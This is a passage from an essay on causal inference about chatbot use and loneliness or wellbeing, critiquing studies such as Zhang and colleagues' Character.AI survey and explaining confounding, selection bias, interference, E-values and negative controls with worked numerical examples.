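Dunn offers an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so she would not expect a few months of chatbot use to change it much, whereas feelings of isolation can shift more easily. That may be right, but answers to a single question are also more easily affected by passing moods and by differences in how people understand it. One significant result and one non-significant result also don't establish that chatbot use affects the two outcomes differently. The two estimates could be close together even if only one is significant,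 so the difference between them needs to be tested directly.

The study provides much stronger evidence than a single survey because it accounts for earlier loneliness and chatbot use. Participants also reported whether they had moved house, ended a relationship, begun a steady one or become a parent between surveys. Break-ups predicted a later fall in social connection but no increase in chatbot use, so they are less likely to explain the results. Illness, bereavement and job loss could still be confounders.

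There is less evidence on adolescents. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. Reverse causation therefore also appears in adolescents and with a different measure, while the evidence that AI causes harm is less consistent.

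### A year on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of the companion chatbot Character.AI, all of whom had used it for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. Because everyone was already a user at the start, the study compares heavier with lighter use and cannot estimate the effect of starting to use the chatbot.

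The researchers measured three aspects of engagement: how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they shared personal information. The outcome was the average of the answers to six questions covering life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. An outcome-wide study would have reported the six separately. The researchers controlled for age, gender, relationship status, how long people had used the platform, and their wellbeing and engagement in the first survey.

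People whose use was one SD more intensive at the second survey had wellbeing 0.08 SD lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14). The corresponding estimates for companionship and disclosure were 0.06 and 0.07 SD. The study measured use and wellbeing in the same survey, so it cannot show that the use came first. People whose lives got worse during the year might have used the chatbot more as a result.

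Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that early engagement leads to later engagement, which lowers wellbeing. They estimate this path by multiplying two coefficients. An extra SD of intensity in the first survey predicted 0.42 SD more intensity in the second. Multiplying 0.42 by −0.08, the coefficient linking later intensity to wellbeing, gives about −0.03 SD of wellbeing. The first coefficient relates an earlier measurement to a later one, but the second has the problem just described, so the product has it too.

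A sensitivity analysis shows the same difficulty. The researchers had no data on use between the surveys, so they simulated it as a mixture of the two measurements, varying the proportions and adding random error. The association with wellbeing stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as the mixture moved towards the earlier measurement. That would happen if recent use did more harm than use a year earlier, or if low wellbeing were increasing people's use. The simulation does not test for an unmeasured confounder.

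Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with other people in person mainly explains the link between engagement and lower wellbeing. Their coefficients suggest a smaller role. An extra standard deviation (SD) of engagement intensity was associated with 0.17 SD less time in person, and an extra SD of time in person was associated with 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives −0.024, while −0.06 remains after accounting for time in person, so time with others explains about 30 per cent of the association. The figures for companionship and disclosure are similar. The remaining association was no longer statistically significant, but it had shrunk only from −0.08 to −0.06 SD. The researchers measured time in person only at the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen for anyone.

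Multiple testing is also a concern. The study measured companionship in two ways, which gives four tests of the association between later engagement and wellbeing, with p-values of 0.025, 0.040, 0.056 and 0.101. None is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5 per cent. When the researchers excluded the 108 people who had stopped using the chatbot, the p-values were 0.003, 0.020, 0.031 and 0.109, and the first three would be significant. But the chatbot's effects on people may have influenced whether they quit, which makes results from the smaller sample harder to interpret.

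The study lost 63 per cent of its participants, mostly because about 60 per cent of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment platform. Around nine in ten of the rest responded. People with higher intensity or wellbeing in the first survey were less likely to return. The odds were 37 per cent lower for each extra standard deviation of intensity and 27 per cent lower for each extra standard deviation of wellbeing. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone at the start and 4.41 among the returners a year later, partly because less happy people were more likely to return.

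To correct for this, the researchers used the Heckman method, which first models who returns and then adds a term from that model to the wellbeing analysis. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with wellbeing. They chose the number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific. This strongly predicted who returned, but people who do a lot of paid online surveys may also be short of money or spend more time at home, either of which could affect their wellbeing.

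### Different uses of the same chatbot

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. It separated seven uses of ChatGPT: conversation, asking questions, seeking advice, writing, programming, organising data and translation. In the cross-sectional analysis, people who asked it more questions or sought more advice tended to be lonelier, which was in turn linked to lower wellbeing. This pattern did not appear in the longitudinal analysis, which looked at change over the six months.

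That comparison is more informative than comparing the two studies by Perlis and colleagues, because it involved the same people, exposures and outcomes. The paper suggests that the effects of asking questions and seeking advice may be short-lived. There may also have been no such effects, and lonely people may simply ask ChatGPT more questions. Or few people may have changed their habits much in six months, leaving too little variation to detect a real effect. The paper still advises developers to present ChatGPT as a tool and not as a substitute for human contact, largely on the basis of the cross-sectional results.

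The longitudinal analysis did link programming with ChatGPT to a decline in wellbeing, and loneliness did not account for it. If none of the seven uses had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 30 per cent chance of at least one false positive, so this result on its own deserves little weight. But *Beyond Frequency* (2026) found a similar association among Chinese university students. How often they used generative AI had almost no association with depressive symptoms (standardised coefficient of −0.016). When the researchers analysed eight purposes separately, they found that programming, writing help and companionship were associated with more symptoms, while searching for information, translation and creative work were associated with fewer.

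Companionship had the weakest of the three unfavourable associations, at 0.039, compared with 0.057 for programming and 0.060 for writing help. This probably doesn't mean that debugging code with an AI is worse for people than confiding in one. Students with heavy workloads probably ask for more help with code and essays, and the workload itself may explain their symptoms. The eight purposes together explained only about two percentage points of the variation in depressive symptoms. Still, the favourable and unfavourable associations may partly offset each other, which would help explain why total use showed almost no association.

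Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a statistical model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were associated with loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it. Heavy use could still increase loneliness indirectly, by shrinking people's social networks or leading to problematic use.

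### Social media posts before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), Yuan, Zhang, Aledavood and colleagues examined Reddit posts, rather than questionnaires, from before and after people started using companion chatbots such as Replika. They used propensity scores to match these users with similar people who had not started using one, and compared how the two groups' language changed. The companion users came to write more about loneliness, suicidal thoughts and relationships with others, and to express more emotion and grief.

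Because the study compares changes, stable differences between the groups matter less, and nobody has to remember how they felt months ago. However, people may start writing about different things even if their lives haven't changed. Loneliness is a common topic on forums about AI companions, so someone who joins one may feel able to discuss it for the first time. More language about grief could likewise indicate distress or a willingness to talk about grief. The matching also cannot account for a crisis that led someone to a chatbot unless the crisis showed in their earlier posts.

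### What the studies controlled for

The table compares the five main survey-based studies with the outcome-wide template.

| Study | Outcomes | Main controls | Multiple testing | Checks related to confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues, survey | Depression, anxiety, irritability | Demographic details | No correction | Added social media use |
| Perlis and colleagues, emulation | Depression | Statistical weighting; outcome measured as change since baseline | One primary outcome | Varied the outcome's definition, which does not test confounding |
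| Folk and Dunn | Emotional isolation, social connection | Earlier loneliness and chatbot use | Presented as exploratory | Considered major life events |
| Zhang and colleagues | One wellbeing score from six questions | Earlier wellbeing and engagement, demographic details, time on the platform | No correction | Simulated the timing of use, which does not test confounding |
| *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* | Wellbeing, with loneliness as a mediator | Change over six months | Seven uses in one model | Compared cross-sectional and longitudinal results |

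The survey by Perlis and colleagues adjusted for social media use, but this was a weak test of whether AI use is just a stand-in for being online a lot. AI use and social media use had a correlation of zero in the data, so adding one could hardly change the estimate for the other. The researchers still take the unchanged association between AI use and depression as a sign that AI use is not just a stand-in. Only 20 per cent of participants counted as daily social media users, which seems low for people recruited online and raises doubts about the measure.

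None of these studies is outcome-wide. They focus on depression, loneliness and general wellbeing, and leave out most of the battery described earlier, including physical health, meaning, character and financial security. They would not show whether a chatbot helped people sleep better or earn more. There appears to be no published study of AI use that applies the whole template.

Folk and Dunn's panel comes closest to an outcome-wide study in its timing, because four waves are enough to measure the controls, the exposure and the outcomes in that order. However, it would need many more people to detect small effects. If 28 per cent of participants used chatbots socially, a simple comparison of users and non-users among the 979 who completed every wave would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 SD on any given one of 20 outcomes after a Bonferroni correction. To have the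 same chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, which is slightly larger than the estimates for wellbeing from Zhang and colleagues' full sample, the study would need about 7,400 people to complete every wave.

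## Why can user data give the wrong causal answer?

A company with millions of users could easily recruit 7,400 people, or even 740,000. A study that large would detect both very small effects and very small biases, and the team could not tell from the results whether it had found an effect or a bias. Epidemiologists look for biases by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects.

### Distress that comes first

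Distress can lead people to a chatbot and also make them lonely later:

chatbot use ← distress → later loneliness

If lonelier people use a chatbot more and tend to stay lonely, use and later loneliness will correlate even if the chatbot has no effect. Controlling for January loneliness helps, but how much depends on how accurately the survey measures it. Suppose true January loneliness correlates at 0.3 with chatbot use and raises July loneliness by 0.6 SD for each SD. Without controls, a regression will show a false association of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 SD per SD of use. If 30 per cent of the variation in the January scores is random error, controlling for those scores cuts the false association to about 0.06 SD. Some remains because, when two people have the same survey score, the heavier user is probably lonelier than the score suggests.

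The same problem can arise in a randomised trial if participants choose how much to use the chatbot. In a trial by Phang and colleagues, a few people used ChatGPT far more than the study required, and they were more likely to report lower emotional wellbeing than at the start. The researchers had not assigned them to heavy use, and OpenAI describes such correlations from the trial as "not causal".

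A life event between surveys is harder to deal with, because the January answers cannot reflect it. Suppose 5 per cent of people go through a break-up in February, and that the break-up raises their chance of using a chatbot in April from 30 to 60 per cent and their July loneliness by 0.5 SD. About 9.5 per cent of April users will have had a break-up, compared with 2.9 per cent of non-users. The chatbot will then appear to raise loneliness by 0.03 SD even if it has no effect. This bias is small, but bereavements, redundancies and illnesses could each add to it.

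There is some evidence that such events matter. A study that compared Reddit posts before and after people took up AI companions also included interviews with 18 active users. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the participants often said they had turned to a companion during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. However, the interviews did not include people who went through a break-up and never used a chatbot.

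Folk and Dunn's year-long panel included such people. Hedrih reports that major life events were not followed by more social use of chatbots. This is better evidence than the interviews, but an analysis of use four months later would miss someone who confided in a chatbot for a few weeks after a break-up and then stopped.

### One stressor and 20 false results

Suppose money trouble, which the survey does not record, correlates at 0.2 with chatbot use among people with the same January characteristics. Suppose also that each standard deviation (SD) of money trouble worsens each of 20 outcomes by 0.3 SD, and that the chatbot affects none of them. People whose use is one SD above average will have 0.2 SD more money trouble on average, so every outcome will look 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 SD worse for them.

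The standard error of each estimate is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of participants. The table shows how many of the 20 false associations would be significant on average.

| Participants | Standard error | Significant at 0.05 | Significant after Bonferroni | Typical 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.14 to 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 9.5 | 2.6 | −0.002 to 0.122 |
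| 10,000 | 0.010 | 20 | 20 | 0.040 to 0.080 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 20 | 0.058 to 0.062 |

With 1,000 participants, the team would probably report two or three harms and call the rest uncertain. With 10,000, it would report that the chatbot makes people worse off in 20 ways, with a typical p-value of about two in a billion, which would pass a Bonferroni correction for 25 million outcomes.

Counting the positive results beyond what chance would produce doesn't help either. If the outcomes were nearly independent, chance would seldom produce more than three positive results, so the team would have 17 extra and could conclude that at least 17 of the associations are real. They are real, because people who use the chatbot more are worse off on every outcome, but the chatbot causes none of these differences.

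Corrections for multiple testing address chance error, which tends to push estimates in different directions and shrinks as a study grows. They don't remove the bias from a stressor missing from the data, which pushes all the estimates in the same direction and doesn't shrink. Vansteelandt and Dukes's formula for the risk of false findings includes bias as θ√n/σ, where θ is the bias and σ/√n is the standard error. With a hundred times as many participants, the same bias is ten times as large relative to the standard error, and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

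Biases that vary across outcomes can also mislead. Suppose they average zero but typically shift an estimate by about one standard error in either direction. A study of 20 independent outcomes then has a 48 per cent chance of at least one false positive by Vansteelandt and Dukes's formula, even after a Bonferroni correction.

Repeating the study would not necessarily expose the error, because other studies that leave out questions about money may have the same error. Zhang and colleagues found associations of 0.06 to 0.08 SD between engagement with Character.AI and lower wellbeing. A stressor as strong as the one in this example would produce a false association of 0.06 SD, which could account for most or all of what they found.

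### When mood and use affect each other

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found signs that isolation leads to chatbot use and that use leads to isolation. If both happen, an earlier effect of the chatbot becomes a reason for using it later:

January use → February mood → March use → April mood

February mood also affects April mood directly. Suppose an extra SD of use in January lowers February mood by 0.10 SD, half of which lasts until April, and an extra SD of use in March lowers April mood by 0.10 SD. An extra SD of use in both months then lowers April mood by 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 SD. Suppose also that people whose February mood is one SD lower use the chatbot 0.2 SD more in March.

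A single ordinary regression of April mood on January and March use gives the wrong total effect whether or not the team controls for February mood, because February mood is a mediator for January use and a confounder for March use. Controlling for it gives an estimate of 0.10 SD, because January's effect passes through February mood and the control removes it. Without the control, the estimate is about 0.25 SD, because the effect attributed to March use includes low mood that was already there.

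Controlling for February mood can also introduce collider bias. If an illness the survey does not record lowers some people's mood in both February and April, January use will look better for people than it is.

VanderWeele and colleagues designed their template for an exposure at one point in time. They leave the effects of a whole history of use to other methods, which need more complex assumptions. They consider it more reasonable to control for exposure from a year or two earlier than from ten years earlier, because habits such as exercise or attending religious services may change a great deal in ten years. Chatbot habits may change within weeks, so even the university team's surveys, three months apart, could miss several rounds of feedback between use and wellbeing.

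### People missing from the data

Selection bias can arise when chatbot use and loneliness both affect who remains in the data:

chatbot use → still in the data ← loneliness

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. In each group, half the people are lonely and score 7 out of 10 for loneliness, while the other half score 3. The chatbot has no effect on anyone. A year later, 90 per cent of the heavy users are still active, whether lonely or not. Among the light users, 80 per cent of the lonely people are still active, but only 40 per cent of the others are. If the company surveys its active users, the heavy users will average 5.0 and the light users 5.7, so heavy use will appear to protect people from loneliness.

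Controlling for each person's loneliness score at the start would remove the bias from people quitting if loneliness never changed, but not if people quit because they had recently made friends or because the chatbot had begun to upset them. A survey inside an app also cannot reach anyone who has deleted the app. Zhang and colleagues recruited through a separate platform, so they could question people who had quit. Among those who returned for the second survey, the odds of still using the chatbot nearly doubled with each additional standard deviation of initial intensity of use.

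VanderWeele and colleagues advise caution with the outcome-wide approach when selection bias may be substantial. One reason is that an unmeasured confounder can explain away a risk ratio only if its associations are stronger than the risk ratio itself, whereas selection bias can often do so with weaker ones. They add that in many studies selection bias is not a serious concern. But a study of a chatbot's current users selects people by their exposure, so it needs a good argument that the resulting bias is small.

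They also urge caution when considerably more than 10 per cent of the data on any covariate, exposure or outcome is missing. The chatbot panels lost far more. About 54 per cent of Folk and Dunn's participants missed at least one survey. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 63 per cent of participants did not return, nor did 84 per cent of those in the emulated trial by Perlis and colleagues. Opt-in surveys can have even more missing data. If 5 per cent of users answer a pop-up questionnaire, outcomes are missing for the other 95 per cent.

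For ordinary gaps in the data, VanderWeele and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which fills in each missing answer several times with plausible values predicted from the person's other answers. They would then compare the results with a complete-case analysis, which uses only people with no missing answers. They suggest that if the two differ greatly, it may be better to abandon the outcome-wide approach and study each outcome separately, with more attention to why answers are missing. Bulbulia plans to use multiple imputation to address selection bias in the New Zealand panel.

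The complete-case and imputed analyses can agree and both be wrong, as VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose chatbot users who become depressed in May don't answer the July survey. Their January answers look like everyone else's, so the imputation gives them ordinary July scores. The complete-case analysis leaves them out. Both analyses therefore miss their depression and find no harm.

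Effects on the people who leave can also outweigh effects on those who stay. In the emulated trial, frequent users' depression scores changed by 0.18 points less than other people's. If frequent users among the 84 per cent who did not return had worsened by one point more than the others, frequent users in the whole sample would have worsened by about 0.8 points more on average. There is no evidence that this happened, but the data could not rule it out.

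### Too few non-users

To estimate the effect of using a chatbot, researchers need to compare users with similar people who do not use one, a condition statisticians call positivity. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion. The Chinese university students in *Beyond Frequency* averaged 4.27 on a five-point scale of how often they used generative AI.

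A shortage of non-users makes estimates less precise. If 9,500 of 10,000 participants use a chatbot, comparing them with the 500 non-users is only about as precise as comparing 950 users with 950 non-users. With weighting, each non-user might stand in for 20 people, so a few unusual non-users could change the result.

More participants would make the estimate more precise, but they might not provide a suitable comparison. Suppose every young programmer in the study uses a chatbot. The regression will still produce an estimate for young programmers, but it will rely on older people and people in other jobs to predict how young programmers would fare without a chatbot. The team cannot use the data to check that prediction. It could avoid the need for nonusers by comparing heavier with lighter users, but that comparison would not measure the effect of having a chatbot versus not having one.

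### Effects on friends and family

The potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) are well defined only if a person's loneliness depends on her own chatbot use and nobody else's. If she stays in to talk to a chatbot, her friend loses company too:

her chatbot use → her friend's loneliness

Statisticians call this interference. VanderWeele and colleagues list it among the problems that need methods beyond their template.

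Suppose 40 per cent of people use a chatbot, and using it raises a person's loneliness by 0.10 SD. Everyone's loneliness also rises in proportion to the share of their friends who use it, by 0.20 SD if all of them do. If users and non-users have equal shares of such friends, users will be 0.18 SD lonelier than they would be without chatbots, and non-users 0.08 SD lonelier. Comparing the two groups gives the correct effect of a person's own use, 0.10 SD. But multiplying that effect by the 40 per cent who use the chatbot gives a rise of 0.04 SD in the population's average loneliness, when the actual rise is 0.12 SD.

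If users tend to befriend one another, comparing users with non-users also misestimates the effect of a person's own use. When 60 per cent of users' friends use a chatbot, compared with 27 per cent of non-users' friends, the gap between the groups grows to about 0.17 SD. A person's use could also benefit others. A man who takes his complaints about work to a chatbot may be better company at dinner, and a survey of users alone would not measure the benefit to his family.

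### Can rich data remove the bias?

VanderWeele and colleagues call economists' scepticism about the no-confounding assumption misguided when applied to every study. They attribute it partly to the data economists often use, which others collected for another purpose and which contain few covariates. Researchers often design large health cohorts, by contrast, to measure possible confounders. If adjusting for the measured characteristics also accounts for much of the influence of unmeasured ones, and a sensitivity analysis shows that only strong confounding could explain the result away, VanderWeele and colleagues think such a study can provide very strong evidence.

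This defence is reasonable for a well-designed cohort, but it depends on rich covariates. A chatbot company's logs, which it collects to run a product, are closer to the data that worry economists. According to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, an article about OpenAI's study of ChatGPT usage, the researchers had ages only for users who had revealed them and estimated the gender split from names. The template's list of covariates goes far beyond age and gender.

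A company might reply that thousands of logged behaviours can make up for a missing questionnaire. The best support for this comes from *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017), which estimated how people influence one another in spreading information and media on Facebook, then checked the results against a large randomised experiment. Without adjustment, the observational estimates were 320 per cent too high. Controlling for demographics and other commonly used variables helped little. Controlling for earlier behaviour closely related to the behaviour under study removed 91 per cent of the bias, and adding more than 3,700 past behaviours raised this to over 97 per cent, leaving an error of less than a tenth of the true effect.

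In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) ran a similar test on 663 advertising experiments at Facebook and had much less success. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features of each user, including outcomes from the previous 30 days. They tried two methods, propensity scores and double machine learning, which models both who sees an advert and how people behave afterwards. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which an advert increased an outcome.

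| Type of outcome | Randomised experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the median effect on purchases almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models, because Facebook chooses adverts through rapid auctions using information it does not usually keep for later analysis. Both methods did better when fewer people had seen the advert, which left more people for comparison. They would therefore probably perform poorly for a chatbot that nearly everyone uses.

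The kind of data available, rather than the number of logged variables, explains why one study succeeded and the other failed. Eckles and Bakshy studied behaviour on Facebook itself, which had a record of closely related past behaviour. Gordon and colleagues also had earlier outcomes, but not the information that determined who saw each advert. A chatbot company usually lacks both kinds of data, because its logs do not show how lonely people were before they signed up or what happened on the evening they decided to open the app. A language model could look for signs of loneliness in people's messages, but only among those who write about their feelings, and only after the chatbot may have begun to affect them.

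## Can sensitivity checks and natural experiments repair the causal claim?

If a chatbot study has no data on people's money troubles or recent break-ups, researchers can work out how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to account for the results. They can also test for bias by checking whether chatbot use appears to affect things it could not affect. A third option is to study occasions when people gained or lost access to a chatbot for reasons that had little to do with how they felt.

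### How strong would hidden distress have to be?

Suppose chatbot users are RR times as likely as non-users to be lonely, even though the chatbot has no effect. Whether unmeasured distress could explain the whole difference depends on how much more common distress is among users (by a factor of R₁) and how much it raises the risk of loneliness (by a factor of R₂).

The bias is largest when every user is distressed, in which case a share 1/R₁ of non-users are distressed too. If someone without distress has a risk of r, the average risk is r × R₂ among users and r × (1 + (R₂ − 1)/R₁) among non-users. The ratio of these averages is the bounding factor, the largest risk ratio that distress alone could produce:

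B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

If distress is twice as common among users as among non-users and doubles the risk of loneliness, it could account for a risk ratio of up to about 1.33.

The E-value is the strength at which distress could just explain the result, if R₁ and R₂ are equal. Putting E in place of both and setting B equal to RR gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0. The solution above 1 is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

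To compute an E-value for an outcome measured in SDs, VanderWeele and colleagues first convert the effect d into an approximate risk ratio, exp(0.91d). An effect of 0.1 SD becomes a risk ratio of 1.10, with an E-value of 1.42, and an effect of 0.2 SD becomes a risk ratio of 1.20, with an E-value of 1.69.

Distress could plausibly explain the smaller effect, 0.1 SD. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, at least moderate depression was about 1.2 times as common among daily AI users as among other people. A hidden confounder with the same imbalance would have to multiply the risk of loneliness by 2.1 to explain away 0.1 SD, which is easily plausible for depression. Such a confounder could hardly explain 0.2 SD, because B cannot exceed the smaller of R₁ and R₂. But the distress that leads someone to open a companion app at midnight may differ much more between users and other people than depression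 in general does. However, if a study controls for earlier mood, only the distress that its mood scores miss can bias the result.

VanderWeele and colleagues recommend calculating a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. This E-value is 1 if the interval includes no effect. Padgett and colleagues calculate both E-values for the Global Flourishing Study, and the table gives them for some of the chatbot associations described earlier.

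| Association | Size | E-value for the estimate (author's calculation) | E-value for the confidence limit (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily AI use and depressive symptoms, Perlis and colleagues' survey | 0.16 SD | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| One SD more intensive Character.AI use and lower wellbeing, Zhang and colleagues | 0.08 SD | 1.36 | 1.11 |
| Two SD more intensive use, same study | 0.16 SD | 1.58 | 1.16 |
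| Frequent AI use and change in depression, Perlis and colleagues' emulated trial | −0.03 SD | 1.20 | 1.00 |

These values are modest but not unusual. In *Positive affect during adolescence and health and well-being in adulthood*, the E-values for loneliness were 1.39 and 1.15. The Character.AI result looks more robust for a difference of two SD than for one, even though the data are the same. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) defend this feature in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, arguing that people whose use differs more probably differ more in other ways too, so the comparison needs a higher E-value. Confounding can hide an effect as well as create one, so the emulated trial's limit of 1.00 does not mean that AI is harmless.

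### The dispute over E-values

Critics object that the E-value only re-expresses the estimate and contains no information about actual confounders. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that it adds no information but think it helps readers, because few can calculate it in their heads. They compare two hypothetical studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, one with a confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.33 and the other with an interval of 1.12 to 1.24. Most readers would treat the two results alike, but the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, respectively.

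A more serious dispute is over what counts as a reassuring value. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum warned in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (2019) that calculating E-values automatically could become an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. They also argued that dozens of weak confounders could together exceed a high E-value. Sander Greenland worried instead that a low E-value can make a sound study look fragile, because the measured controls may already capture most of a hidden confounder's effect.

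Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, show that both worries can be justified in the same data. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether users of anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis. They treated the 14 recorded confounders as the complete list and took the adjusted risk ratio of 1.15 as the true one. Without any controls the ratio was 1.24, a bias of 7 per cent, and its E-value was 1.79. The omitted confounders had strengths of about 10 and 261 under the definitions used for the bounding factor. These values are so large because the definitions compare the most extreme combinations of characteristics, however rare. The E-value could therefore have led a reader to badly underestimate the hidden confounders, even though knowing their strength would have led the reader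 to badly overestimate the bias.

The February break-ups in the previous section's example have the same problem on a smaller scale. They were 3.3 times as common among chatbot users and raised loneliness by 0.5 SD, which gives a bounding factor of 1.34. That is enough to explain an effect of about 0.32 SD, but the actual bias was 0.03 SD because few people had a break-up.

VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur reply that if several strong confounders are missing, researchers should probably find better data. Sjölander and Greenland think researchers would then be giving up on their existing data too easily, since the bias may still be small.

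Researchers often seem to interpret E-values as they please. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, examined 87 papers. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, point out that omitting E-values is often worse, because 52 of 69 comparison papers without them did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They want researchers to name the likely missing confounders and to compare each E-value with the associations of the measured ones. If divorce, for example, predicts loneliness with a risk ratio of 1.6, an E-value of 1.42 gives little assurance that unmeasured confounding doesn't explain the result.

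VanderWeele and Mathur consider the E-value most helpful when researchers have measured every known confounder or all but one. A company with only its chat logs is missing many, so by their standard it should not rely on E-values. The university team, with its long January questionnaire, could make better use of them.

### Testing for effects that cannot exist

A negative control outcome is an outcome that chatbot use cannot affect but hidden confounders can. If chatbot use in April still predicts it after the usual adjustments, those adjustments have left some bias. A negative control exposure is something that cannot affect loneliness but that people take up for the same reasons they take up a chatbot.

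Controls are hard to find for a product that gives advice on nearly everything. The table assesses some candidates for the university team's study.

| Proposed control | Bias it could reveal | Is it suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: death of a close relative between April and July | Worry about a relative who was already ill | Yes. A chatbot could hardly affect it. |
| Outcome: a car or boiler breaking down | Money trouble | Mostly. The survey must ask about the breakdown, because a chatbot could help with the repair. |
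| Outcome: number of colds | Poor general health | No. People who stay in with a chatbot may catch fewer. |
| Outcome: loneliness before the person ever used a chatbot | Differences that came first | Yes, but the team needs an earlier survey that it has not already used as a control. |
| Exposure: use of a weather app | Heavy phone use in general | Only for that. Distress gives nobody a reason to check the weather. |
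| Exposure: chatbot use the following October | Lasting differences between people | No. July loneliness could lead to October use. |
| Exposure: being on a waiting list for a companion app | Reasons for wanting a companion | Yes, if people don't use a rival app while they wait. |

Finding no association between chatbot use and a negative control is reassuring only if the hidden confounder affects the control strongly enough for the study to detect. A break-up doesn't affect height, for instance, so finding no association with height wouldn't show whether break-ups had confounded the results.

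Drug-safety researchers, who search health records for side effects, use dozens of negative controls at once. They choose pairs with no plausible connection, such as a blood-pressure drug and ingrown toenails, and run the same analysis on each. The true effects are all zero, so the estimates show how large the bias typically is. The researchers summarise it by its average, μ, and its spread, σ, after allowing for chance. They then recalculate the test statistic for the result they care about:

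calibrated z = (estimate − μ) / √(σ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error. This procedure is called empirical calibration.

In the previous section's example, unrecorded money trouble created a false association of 0.06 SD in a study of 10,000 people, with a standard error of 0.01 and a p-value of about two in a billion. Suppose 30 negative controls give an average bias of 0.03 SD with a spread of 0.02 SD. The calibrated z is (0.06 − 0.03)/0.022, or 1.3, and the p-value rises to 0.18. Even with unlimited participants it would be 0.13, because the spread of the biases does not shrink as the study grows. Calibration therefore keeps a company from treating a huge user base as strong evidence, but with biases like these the company would also usually miss a real effect of 0.03 SD.

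The method assumes that the bias in the loneliness estimate resembles the biases in the controls. Distress probably affects loneliness much more than boilers, so calibration may remove too little of the bias. A drug-safety team can choose controls from thousands of diagnoses, whereas a chatbot team might struggle to find 30 good ones. A sensible start would be to use a handful as warnings of bias, without recalibrating any estimates.

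### When mood and use influence each other

Ordinary regression gives the wrong total effect when mood and chatbot use influence each other, so researchers can use a marginal structural model instead. They weight people so that earlier mood no longer predicts later use, then leave mood out of the final regression.

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot in January and half of them are in a low mood in February. In March, 80 per cent of that half and 40 per cent of the other half still use it, so 60 per cent use it overall. Each person's weight is the overall probability of what they did in March, whether they used the chatbot or not, divided by the probability of doing the same given their February mood.

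| February mood | Uses in March | People | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 40 | 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 | 30 |
| Low | No | 10 | 0.40/0.20 = 2.00 | 20 |
| Not low | Yes | 20 | 0.60/0.40 = 1.50 | 30 |
| Not low | No | 30 | 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 | 20 |

After weighting, half of the March users and half of the March non-users had been in a low mood in February. The researchers can therefore regress April mood on January and March use without controlling for February mood, which keeps the part of January use's effect that passes through February mood in the estimate. In the previous section's example, where the two regressions gave 0.10 and 0.25 SD, this method would recover the correct total of 0.15 SD.

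The method can support a causal claim only if the researchers have measured, at every time point, everything that influences both use and later mood. They also need a correct model of who uses the chatbot, and both users and non-users at every level of mood. Because mood and use can change within weeks, the method suits short, frequent questionnaires.

When exposure is repeated, hidden confounding can bias the estimate at each time point. Sium (2026), in *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings*, extends the E-value to this case by assuming that these biases multiply. If they are equal across T time points, each needs to account for only RR^(1/T), so the ordinary formula is applied to that smaller number. In Sium's simulation, a risk ratio of 1.73 had an E-value of 2.85 with confounding at one time point but only 1.96 at each of two.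 By the same formula, an effect of 0.2 SD from a year of chatbot use has an E-value of 1.69 if the confounding occurs once, but only 1.14 each month if it recurs monthly. A bad year at work could easily be that strong a confounder every month.

### Comparing people with themselves

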